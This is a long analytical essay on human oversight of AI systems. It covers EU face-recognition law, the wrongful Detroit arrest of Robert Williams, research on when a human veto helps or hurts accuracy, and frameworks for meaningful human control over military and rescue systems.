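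The Act distinguishes between live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, and later searches, in which police compare a recorded image with a database. Recognition after a short delay still counts as live, so police can't avoid the stricter rules by waiting briefly.

| | Live use in public places | Later searches |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding certain victims or missing persons, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Needs a link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a real threat of an offence or a specific missing person |
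| Permission | From a court or independent authority beforehand, or requested within 24 hours if urgent | From a court or other authority beforehand, or requested within 48 hours, but not needed for the first identification of a potential suspect |
| In application | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

Live use also requires a national law that allows it and an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Police may use the system live only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. In both columns, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, based only on the system's output.

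Article 14 adds a stricter check for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to an airport gate that only compares a traveller with their own passport photograph.

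The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because these services are the most likely to use such systems and to detain someone based on the result. The exception may be justified when officers have only seconds to find an attacker in a crowd, but there is much less reason for it when they are investigating a theft from weeks ago. National lawmakers could distinguish between these cases.

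### When a decision is "solely" automated

Police in the EU already have to follow the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 law on how they handle personal data. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A national or EU law may allow such decisions if it includes safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as biometric data that identify someone, need suitable extra protection.

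The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it is easy to avoid if one glance from an officer makes a decision human. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read a similar rule in general data protection law more strictly. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A face match that officers nearly always accept is arguably also an automated decision, but *SCHUFA* did not concern the police.

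EU countries run software on airline booking data to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the same court was more specific, requiring a person to review each match individually, using clear criteria, before the authorities act on it. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had ruled out at least five of every six people the software flagged. Human review can therefore remove many false alarms, at least when reviewers have other information to consult. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining matches were wrong, or whether reviewers dismissed anyone they should have stopped.

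### An officer confirms a match

Suppose police in an EU country have a blurred image of an unknown man stealing from a shop, and the high-risk rules already apply. They search a database of photographs, and the software proposes a match. They don't need a court's permission, because this is the first identification of a potential suspect and the image comes directly from the offence. Two officers must then separately confirm the match, unless national law has removed the requirement for a second officer. The police must record the search in the case file.

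The officers' task is harder than it sounds, because the software has searched perhaps millions of faces for the one most like the thief's. If the thief is not in the database, it may still return a photo of an innocent man who looks very like him. The software chose Peter because he resembles the thief, so the resemblance that persuades the officers adds little new evidence.

How much a second officer helps depends on whether the two officers make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 100 searches the software proposes the thief 70 times and an innocent lookalike 30 times. An officer who accepts 90% of the correct matches and half of the wrong ones confirms 63 thieves and 15 innocent people, so about 19% of the confirmed matches are wrong. If a second officer who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes must also confirm each match, the share falls to about 12%. If the second officer looks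 at the same two photographs and makes the same mistakes, it stays at about 19%.

Suppose that instead of calling in the second officer, the first one checks where each suspect was on the day, which clears 12 of the 15 innocent people and none of the thieves. Only about 5% of the remaining matches would then be wrong. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but evidence from outside the photographs will usually be more useful than another look at them.

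Confirming the match also doesn't justify an arrest by itself. The European Convention requires reasonable suspicion, which means facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. If two officers agree that Peter looks like the thief, they have a reason to investigate him, but it would be risky to treat their agreement as grounds for arresting him.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

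In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches worth $3,800 from a shop in 2018. *The New York Times* reported in June 2020 that the case had begun with a face-recognition search that matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case.

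Several people had checked the match. A state police examiner reviewed the search result and sent it to Detroit with a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead, not grounds for arrest. A detective then put Williams' photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft and was comparing the photographs with the same video. A magistrate signed the arrest warrant.

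Because of these checks, the arrest was not formally based on the software alone. But each person relied on the same image or on somebody else's judgement of it, and nobody appears to have established where Williams was at the time of the theft. The line-up made the evidence look stronger than it was, because it presented a possible match from the software as a witness's identification. The error became obvious only after the arrest, when Williams held the image from the video next to his face.

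A witness who saw the culprit can make the same mistake, because a line-up built around a lookalike makes a wrong choice more likely. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after face recognition matched her to a woman in a video and the victim picked her photo from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped her case too.

The United States had no federal law on police face recognition when Detroit police arrested Williams. He sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. The police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold such a line-up, they need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The department must also train officers in the technology's risks and review earlier cases in which it led to an arrest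 warrant.

The AI Act requires people to confirm a face-recognition match and forbids decisions based "solely" on it, but it does not specify what else the police must have. Detroit's settlement is more precise because it requires evidence that doesn't come from the match, which was missing in Williams' case. An EU country could adopt a similar requirement, since the European Commission's text of Article 26 allows member states to pass stricter laws on face-recognition searches done after the fact.

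## Where the evidence, the ethics and the law conflict

Detroit could write a better rule because the failure, the arrest of an innocent man, was easy to see. Knowing what to change is harder when everyone has followed the rules. A city that buys the stadium system might comply with the law and still depend on an operator who can't do what lawmakers expect. Or it might choose the most accurate arrangement and leave the victims' families with nobody to hold responsible.

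### A duty that people perform badly

Lawmakers often require people to supervise software without evidence that people can do it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress officials' freedom to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

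Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these protections. He cites a London study of live face recognition in which police officers judged matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches really were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

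Newer AI does not obviously make this easier. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Green also thinks oversight rules do harm, because they let agencies adopt software they would otherwise have to defend. In his best example, a 2016 case, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a computer's prediction of reoffending when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the prediction. But such software is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, and then it needs a better safeguard than the judge's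 discretion. The stadium operator would be in a similar position if the city told them the system chooses better than people do, but that they must not rely on it.

Some evidence counts against Green's pessimism. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how child-welfare staff in an American county handled calls when their software showed miscalculated risk scores. The staff overrode the software more often when its score was wrong, apparently because they used what they had heard in the call or found in the county's records. They still followed up 57% of the calls that the software had wrongly placed in its mandatory category, although some of those calls may have deserved it for other reasons. Unlike the stadium operator, these workers had information that the software lacked.

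A lawyer can reply that evidence of poor performance is a reason to enforce a duty properly rather than abolish it. Pilots must pass tests before they carry passengers, and the law could likewise demand proof that oversight works before anyone uses a system. Green similarly would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, first in laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will do the job. The agency would also have to publish its case, get approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring how its staff use the software.

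Armed forces could adopt the same idea. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object that neither "meaningful human control" nor the American "appropriate human judgment" has measurable criteria. They want performance benchmarks, failure audits and tests in unfamiliar conditions, whichever principle a state prefers.

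This reply is convincing for software whose use can be delayed, such as a tool for searching police photographs. It is weaker if a city already expects drone attacks, because people would also be harmed if the city refused to use an unproven system. Green points out that even perfect oversight would not make it right to use software that violates people's rights, and that better oversight could make such software harder to oppose.

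The law would also need to set a minimum standard for operators' performance. Whether catching 60% of a system's mistakes is good enough depends on how often the operator also overrides its good choices.

### Accuracy against responsibility

Suppose the system makes the right choice with probability a. The operator vetoes a share f of its right choices and a share h of its wrong ones. After vetoing a wrong choice, the operator picks a right option with probability r.

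The outcome is right in two ways. Either the system was right and the operator let its choice stand, which happens with probability a(1 − f), or the system was wrong and the operator both noticed and found a right option, which happens with probability (1 − a)hr. Adding these gives

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)hr

This counts every veto of a right choice as an error, which is too harsh if another option would have been just as good.

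The veto helps if it corrects more errors than it introduces, so the break-even point is where af = (1 − a)hr. Solving for a gives

a = hr / (f + hr)

If the system alone is more accurate than the break-even point, the veto makes the results worse. The table uses the illustrative values f = 0.1, h = 0.6 and r = 0.7, which put that point at 0.42/0.52, or about 81%. The last column keeps h and r the same and shows how many right choices the operator could veto before the harm outweighed the benefit.

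| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy with the veto | Most right choices the operator can veto without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.6% | 18% |
| 81% | 81% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.2% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 0.4% |

The same operator who improves the decisions of a mediocre system worsens those of a good one, so a law that simply requires a human veto can do more harm as the systems improve.

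*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of these quantities. It combined more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they accepted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were far less stubborn and usually gave in to the robot.

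Given how often these disagreements arose, people rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers and corrected about 45% of its wrong ones. At those rates, human intervention lowers accuracy when the AI is right more than about 71% of the time. The AI was above that level, so its answers would have been 3 or 4 points more accurate without human intervention. This estimate is approximate because the figures are averages over very different tasks and the AI advised people instead of deciding first.

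*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for lie detection. In the experiment, 373 people judged whether written accounts, for instance of a car accident, were true. A fictitious AI gave a verdict on each account and was right either 89% or 54% of the time. Participants' changes to the AI's verdicts reduced the accuracy of the 89% version and did not significantly improve the 54% version. They disagreed with the AI more often when it was more confident, especially when it judged an account to be false.

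Laypeople detect lies no better than chance, so they are unlikely to improve on a good detector. But their reluctance to accuse people is reasonable. For a border guard, wrongly accusing an honest traveller may be worse than believing a liar, even though both mistakes lower accuracy equally.

A veto that lowers accuracy can still reduce harm if some errors are worse than others. In the 90% row, the operator overturns 90 right choices in every 1,000 and corrects 42 wrong ones. The veto therefore prevents more harm than it causes if the errors it corrects are, on average, more than 90/42, or about 2.1, times as harmful as those it introduces. That is plausible for a weapon that occasionally mistakes a hospital for a barracks, if a wrong veto usually only means the crew must try again later.

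The operator also doesn't have to review everything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that an AI's ratings became more accurate when humans took over the cases where the AI was less confident. The formula shows why. Suppose the system with 90% accuracy is confident in four-fifths of cases, and is right in 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Letting the operator review every case lowers accuracy to 85.2%, but letting them review only the uncertain fifth raises it to 91.1%.

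This depends on the system detecting when it might be wrong. The stadium system would probably report high confidence about the park because it had counted the people correctly, and it could not detect that the count left something out.

Berger and colleagues propose another arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.5 points on average. But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than people who received advice, so it is less attractive where a rare error could be catastrophic. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, and an air-defence crew may not have time to consult one.

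If none of these arrangements is available, the city has to decide whether responsibility is worth the lost accuracy. In the 90% example, the city would make about five fewer right choices in every 100 with the veto. The best argument for accepting this loss is that we already accept a similar one in court. A statistical model might predict guilt better than a jury, but few people would let it convict anyone, because a defendant is entitled to a hearing before people who can be held accountable for their verdict. Perhaps people the state puts in danger are also entitled to a human decision.

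The comparison with a jury only weakly supports the stadium operator's role, because a jury hears the defendant's side and may deliberate for days, while the operator gets three head counts and 30 seconds. The city would be giving up accuracy for a decision that only resembles the kind people might be entitled to.

Responsibility may also be possible without the veto. The officer who approved the system can answer for it, and so can the state. Victims may also be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

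Some value responsibility mainly because it makes people careful. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame a machine have less reason to make sure nothing goes wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite experiments in which people lied more and behaved less socially when they felt less responsible. If that happens in armed forces too, removing responsibility could eventually lead to deaths. But if responsibility makes operators more careful, they should catch more errors or spoil fewer good choices in tests, so the accuracy calculation already includes this benefit. The worry is also a reason to hold engineers and commanders responsible, since they have far more influence over a.

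For a defence system such as the one at the stadium, responsibility alone is therefore a weak reason to keep a veto that leads to more deaths. It is a better reason when a weapon deliberately attacks people. A mistaken veto often does less harm in such cases, and according to the dignity argument, the victims have a claim to a human decision regardless of its accuracy.

### What people accept and whom they blame

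Suppose tests showed that the stadium system kills fewer people without an operator. Many citizens would still object, since in ARI's poll 73% of American adults wanted a human to approve lethal force. Someone who judges systems by their results would say the majority is wrong and the city should save the extra lives.

The majority has two good replies. The practical one is that governments will need public support before they hand ethical decisions to machines, which is partly why Tolmeijer and colleagues recruited ordinary people. The other is that a democratic government shouldn't impose an unfamiliar risk on people without asking them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already applies this principle to surveillance technology. According to Green, city departments there must publish a report on a proposed system and discuss it at a public meeting before the council approves or rejects it.

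But a majority may approve a system that mostly puts other people at risk. Residents of a crowded district might vote for one that usually brings drones down over a thinly populated district, where far fewer voters live. Public approval is therefore a reason to use a system only if its rules also protect the outvoted minority. A decision made after the city has published its test results also deserves more weight than a poll.

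Citizens can accept a risk on behalf of their city, but their opinion should count for much less in deciding whom to blame, since agreeing that an operator is guilty doesn't make him guilty.

Green's account of Robert Williams' arrest shows how easily people blame those closest to a mistake. The three companies that had supplied the face-recognition system blamed the investigators, as did Detroit's police chief, who called their work "sloppy" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet Green reports that the chief himself admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the people who used the system.

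He is right that somebody has to answer for buying and keeping such a system. But blaming the chief does not excuse a detective who doesn't check where a suspect was at the time of the crime. The public's habit of blaming the nearest person may encourage care, but in the wrong people if the fault lay in the purchase, because the next detective would inherit the same software.

Organisations can also influence what people accept and whom they blame. Green describes how Austria's employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. A city that described the stadium system in both these ways could take credit for every drone the system stopped and blame the operator for what happened at the kindergarten.

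### An operator who satisfies the rule but fails the ethical test

The AI Act may not apply to the stadium system, but the city could write the oversight duties of Article 14 into its contract with the supplier. An auditor could then use a list like the one in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the article into checks, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time and assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. An auditor in a hurry would probably pass the system, because the operator has a working veto, a training certificate and the authority to use both the screen and the button.

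Yet the same operator, who sees only numbers, fails the tracking and tracing conditions. The operator appears to satisfy the rule but adds nothing that matters morally.

A lawyer's best reply is that the auditor has misread the rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets Article 14 as requiring a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. Someone who can't notice a bad choice has no reason to press the button, even if they are able to. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a log may satisfy the duty to keep records and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. For example, a record that the operator confirmed the park after 12 seconds doesn't show what they could see.

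The strict interpretation removes much, but not all, of the conflict. A well-trained operator who knows that the system only counts people understands its limits, as Article 14 requires. But without a picture of the sites, that operator still cannot respond to the children.

A rule can also forbid an arrangement that passes the ethical test. The commander who tested the system, excluded parks and schools and signed for the result can meet both conditions with nobody at the console. A law requiring a person to confirm every crash site would prohibit her arrangement but allow the uninformed operator's. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) finds a similar contrast within EU law. The data protection rule against "solely" automated decisions seems to require a person in each decision, while Article 14 requires effective oversight, which someone can provide without taking part in every case. The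 paper argues that this second kind of oversight may protect people better.

Simple rules are easier to inspect and fairer to enforce, though. An inspector can check whether a veto works and who signed an order. It is much harder to check whether a system responds to the relevant moral reasons, particularly when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. It would also be unfair to punish an officer for breaking a rule that nobody can apply with confidence. But organisations can satisfy a simple rule with little effort. A more specific rule could reduce this problem, for example by requiring that the operator see a live picture of every proposed site. An inspector can check whether this happens, and the picture lets the operator notice the children.

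McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, suggests that technical and legal work fit together badly partly because developers usually describe the relationship between people and AI in terms of trust, while lawyers and diplomats talk about control. Developers accept some uncertainty about what a system will do, and they want users to trust it as much as its abilities justify. Lawyers and diplomats use "control" to mean that people can reliably guide the system or keep it within limits. Trust is almost absent from the regulatory debate, and McFarland finds almost nothing in existing law about how people should relate to the weapons they operate.

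Trust researchers and data protection regulators can judge the same operator in opposite ways. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, and its operator confirms exactly those choices and vetoes the rest. A trust researcher would call this ideal. But under the European and British data protection guidance that Green cites, very frequent agreement is a sign that the machine is really deciding alone. The regulators' concern is reasonable, because an operator who vetoed 2% of the choices at random would have the same agreement rate. To tell the two operators apart, one has to know which choices were wrong and measure f and h.

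McFarland takes two views of trust and control from research on organisations. One is that they are substitutes, so the more you trust a system, the less you need to control it, and the other is that they reinforce each other. He suggests that the law should limit what a system may do without prescribing how to stay within those limits, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust the system beyond them.

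For the stadium, this could mean a rule against any crash site where the camera shows children or isn't working. Within that limit, the operator could rely on the system's calculations. This is a sensible division of labour, but it works only for limits precise enough for engineers to build into the system. They could build in "no site without a working camera", but "no excessive harm to civilians" is too vague.

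### The stadium drone judged three ways

For the version in which the system preselects the park and the operator sees only numbers, the three approaches lead to these verdicts:

| | Question | Verdict | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| User studies | Can the operator recognise a bad choice in time? | Very probably not when the danger is missing from the screen, as the garden party is | How often trained operators catch planted errors and spoil good choices, with this screen and time limit |
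| Ethics | Should this operator have the last word? | Not as things stand, because the veto adds no relevant information and exposes the operator to unfair blame | Whether children's lives should count for more, and how harmful the errors are that the veto corrects and introduces |
| Law | Must a person approve the crash site, and is this arrangement lawful? | In war, probably no duty to approve each site, but planners must take feasible precautions. In peacetime, a system that can't detect who is below is hard to defend | Whether there is an armed conflict, who runs the system, and whether a live picture was feasible |

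None of the approaches supports the system in this form, but all of them support showing the operator who is at each site or excluding places such as parks beforehand. Much of the apparent conflict here came from asking whether a human was in control before asking what the human could see.

A different conflict arises if the operator has a camera. Suppose it shows 30 people in the park, nearly all of them small children, and 40 adults at the next site, and everyone at either site has the same chance of being killed. The operator vetoes the park. In wartime, the duty to minimise civilian deaths counts against this choice because it raises the expected number of deaths, but anyone who thinks children deserve special protection would say that making such choices is the operator's job.

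More data can't settle this, because researchers need an answer before they can score the test. The veto adds to f, the share of good choices that the operator spoils, if the park was the right choice, and to h if it was the wrong one.

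## Procedures that combine user tests, ethics and law

Several groups have written procedures for combining value judgements (such as whether the park is the right choice), test results and legal advice when an organisation designs, buys or uses a system. These procedures help people collect the right findings but help much less when the findings conflict.

### Rating a robot before buying it

In *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) present a checklist for procurement officers. The Swiss defence department's technology centre funded the work, which draws on the research literature, 21 expert interviews and a two-day workshop held at the University of Zurich's invitation. The schema covers robots for military, police, border and rescue work, but not cyber systems, and it has three steps.

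Evaluators first check whether the schema applies. The machine must be able to sense, compute, communicate and act physically on its surroundings. They then rate its autonomy as low, medium or high in five respects: energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with its surroundings, learning and mobility. The schema excludes machines that score low on all five and includes those that score high on at least one. Evaluators decide the remaining cases individually. The schema applies to the stadium system because its drones move around a changing environment by themselves.

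The physical requirement excludes many systems, probably including software that only recommends targets, such as the Gospel. Such software moves nothing, although people may die as a result of its recommendations. Christen and colleagues warn that a system outside the schema is not necessarily ethically safe.

In the second step, evaluators ask whether the designers meant the machine to harm people or destroy objects. They look for a kinetic weapon, a device that damages the senses or nervous system, a design meant to terrify people, or other destructive equipment. A rescue robot with none of these must meet 29 criteria, and an armed robot must meet those plus eight more. The stadium system exists to bring down drones, so all 37 criteria should apply. If an army passes a robot on to the police, the evaluation starts again.

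In the third step, evaluators give each criterion a weight and a colour. Green means that the system reliably meets the criterion, amber that there is considerable doubt, and red that it fails. Grey means that the criterion doesn't apply, so it doesn't count. For the version of the stadium system in which the operator sees only numbers, five of the ratings might look like this:

| Criterion | Question for the evaluator | Likely rating |
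|---|---|---|
| Override | Can the operator always take back control? | Green, because the operator can pick another site |
| Ethical decision framing | Does the system choose and leave the operator little more than a chance to say no? | Red |
| Control of the autonomy | Does the operator know the system's limits, and does evidence show that they can intervene in time under pressure? | Red if they don't know that it only counts people, amber if they know but nobody has tested them under pressure |
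| Dilemmas | Would trained professionals choose similarly, or could someone reasonably justify the choice? | Disputed, because people disagree about whether children should count for more |
| Proportionality | Does a human control every assessment of proportionality? | Green if the system waits for confirmation, red if it acts without one |

Most supervised machines would get a red for decision framing, which fits Christen and Burri's later proposal that the human should decide first. But a checker whose veto nobody could override would get a red for the override criterion. User studies matter for the third row, because an evaluator can't give a green there without evidence about operators under pressure. The last row is too generous, because an operator who confirms a site without knowing who is there could still get a green.

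The result is a count of greens, ambers, reds and greys. No number of reds rules a system out, but the more reds and ambers there are, the stronger the justification the buyer must give. The count alone could mislead, because a system with one red for decision framing looks better than one with three reds for its appearance, its public information and its effects on wildlife. Weights should correct this, but the schema has no formula for combining them with the colours.

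Some of the descriptions also have gaps. If the public hasn't debated a weapon, its rating for public opinion is grey, so a buyer who avoids debate gets a better rating than one whose debate goes badly. The ratings for lethality don't cover a weapon that the maker and the buyer both intend to be lethal but nobody has tested properly.

Weapons review stays separate because it must determine clearly whether a weapon is lawful. A weapon that fails is therefore unacceptable, however many green ratings it has. If it passes but the ethical and test criteria conflict, the buyer has a list of the conflicts and still has to resolve them. Christen and colleagues did not ask the experts to endorse the schema, but the experts' advice makes the questions more credible. It does not show that officers who use the schema buy better systems.

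### Tightening one limit when another fails

A buyer can respond to a red rating by changing how people will use the system. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the options in a report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the ICRC. In their view, the user of an autonomous weapon needs reasonable certainty about its effects in a particular place, and has to exercise judgement about the use of force there. Three kinds of measure can help:

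- Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target, its area and time of operation, and its effects. It may also have to shut down if something goes wrong.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians away, for example through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Measures for human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

Planners choose a combination of control measures after examining the weapon, the place where it will be used and the people who will operate it. If one measure is weak, they have to tighten the others. For instance, if an enemy can jam the communication link, supervision may be impossible, so the weapon would need a narrower range of targets and an automatic shutdown.

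Boulanin and colleagues think weapons that attack people will probably always need human supervision or direct human control. A soldier can surrender at any moment, and an exclusion zone does not protect him if the weapon fails to detect the surrender. Weapons that attack objects may not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if other limits reliably protect civilians.

Limits on the environment get less attention than vetoes, but they can be very effective. The city could close the park on match days, which would save the children even if the screen were poor and the operator slow. But such limits can also fail. Armies used fences and warning signs to keep civilians out of minefields, but these did so little that states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

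Supervision may need far more people than planners expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

If the stadium had four defence drones with one net gun each, the formula would require 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people. Enemark discusses plans for one pilot to supervise five armed drones. If each drone carried one weapon, the formula would require 11 people. The formula is only a rule of thumb and would be impractical for a swarm of hundreds, but it gives a reason to question the assumption that a single operator is enough.

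Before an army buys a weapon, user trials can show whether the planned supervision works. If it doesn't, the designers have to change the supervision before anyone deploys the weapon. So test results can change the combination of measures, not just add another rating.

The report is less clear about conflicts. Boulanin and colleagues write that users must "balance" legal compliance, moral responsibility and military effectiveness, but an army can't set aside a legal duty to be more effective. Elsewhere they treat the law as a minimum to which ethics may add limits, especially for weapons used against people. This order is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much effectiveness an army should give up for an ethical limit that the law does not require.

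Participants in a 2019 workshop applied the measures to fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues found this helpful for seeing how the right combination of measures depends on the circumstances. The workshop did not test whether planners who use the measures harm fewer civilians.

### Building control into the design

Limits on use can only do so much if the designers have left the operator with nothing to control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore tried to turn tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can build. The group, from Delft University of Technology, included engineers, philosophers and designers, and arrived at four properties by brainstorming:

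1. People define the situations in which the system may act, morally as well as technically, and it stays within them.
2. People and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities and limits.
3. The people responsible for the system have both the authority and the ability to control it.
4. Anyone investigating the system's actions can link them to decisions by people who knew that they were responsible.

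The first property extends an idea from automated driving, where manufacturers specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits. A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it only for nails. Similarly, the stadium system can bring a drone down on a school, but the city could forbid this. The researchers accept that moral boundaries will often remain unclear, so people must be able to decide when a situation falls outside them.

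The second property fails if the stadium operator assumes that the system takes children into account, a belief that training could correct.

The third property is the most useful of the four for the stadium case. It requires that people have no more responsibility than authority, and no more authority than ability. The operator is responsible for the crash and has the authority to pick another site, but can barely tell which site is better. This requirement also closes the loophole in tracing, since an engineer without authority could no longer be the responsible person.

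The fourth property requires people who make important decisions to know at the time that they are responsible, and to record what they decided. After the deaths in the park, investigators could then find out who chose to leave out the camera. If the log covered only the operator's last 30 seconds, they would be led to the wrong person.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful control, but don't think they guarantee it. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave a detailed analysis of each case to decide how much is enough. They also note that people can have full control of a system and use it immorally. A city that deliberately brought drones down on its poorest district could satisfy all four properties, so the properties don't replace a legal review or an ethical judgement about the purpose. They illustrated the properties with automated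 cars and hiring software, but did not test whether designers who follow them build better systems.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Designers also have to decide which tasks go to people and which to machines. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, describes reusable patterns for dividing the work. Under its rule, people make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may carry out a moral decision that a person made earlier, as a torpedo does when it hits the ship that the crew chose as its target. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is a harder case, which the paper leaves to expert judgement.

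They use the example of a surveillance drone that may have to choose between inspecting an area thoroughly and respecting people's privacy by flying higher:

| Pattern | What happens with the drone | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The human takes over when a moral question arises | The operator sees civilians and decides how high to fly | The operator notices in time |
| The human decides beforehand | An officer forbids low flights over civilians before the mission | The officer foresees the situation |
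| The human decides beforehand and can adjust at the last moment | The officer sets the rule and somebody reviews it during the flight | Foresight, and enough time to reconsider |
| The machine recognises a moral question and hands over | The drone detects civilians and asks the operator | The machine recognises what matters |
| The machine makes the moral decision | The drone uses a model of human values to choose its height | The model is right |

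Handing over control would not work in the stadium case because the system can't recognise that children are in the park. Taking over would work only if the operator had a camera. Deciding beforehand could work without a camera if the planners thought to exclude parks.

The moral and technical parts of a task can be hard to separate. Estimating how many people are at a crash site looks technical, but choosing to ignore who they are is a moral decision. A team that assigns the whole calculation to the machine may make that decision without anyone noticing.

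van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to try out a mission in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill alongside an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. In the scenario, an explosion had hit a block of flats. One team searched for victims while another secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. A week later, the soldiers discussed which values mattered in such a mission.

Some soldiers did not want more control if it meant approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers concluded that the next design should limit communication but give soldiers more information about the robot's location and activities. These two requirements could easily conflict. In the discussion, one soldier wanted care always to come before speed. That rule is clear, but victims who need help urgently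 could die if soldiers follow it.

The exercise showed designers what soldiers needed, but it did not compare the patterns, because the researchers had not yet chosen any for the team. They acknowledge that a pattern can support human control without guaranteeing it. The soldiers' views can also help identify a conflict between values, but a discussion among eight soldiers can't resolve that conflict for the civilians in the building.

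### Nurses who shared decisions with a machine

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) is a related study that did compare patterns. Experienced ambulance nurses played a doctor in a simulated pandemic and worked with an artificial agent to assign patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few places to follow all the medical guidelines, so someone had to choose which patients would go without.

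The nurses tried three patterns. In one, they made every decision with the agent's advice, while the other two gave the agent more autonomy. The agent explained how confident it was, which facts about a patient had influenced it and why it preferred one option to another. The researchers asked the nurses to think aloud and interviewed them about their experience.

The nurses felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They hardly used the explanations during the task, though they said afterwards that they were useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest time pressure or too much trust in the agent as possible reasons. A buyer who relied only on interviews might therefore pay for explanations that nurses would hardly use in an emergency.

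The researchers propose three measures of meaningful control: whether people feel in control, whether the team follows official guidelines, and whether its actions match people's own moral values. The study explored the first. Feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control, since people can misjudge their own supervision, as the Zurich students did. The study therefore doesn't show which pattern leads to better decisions.

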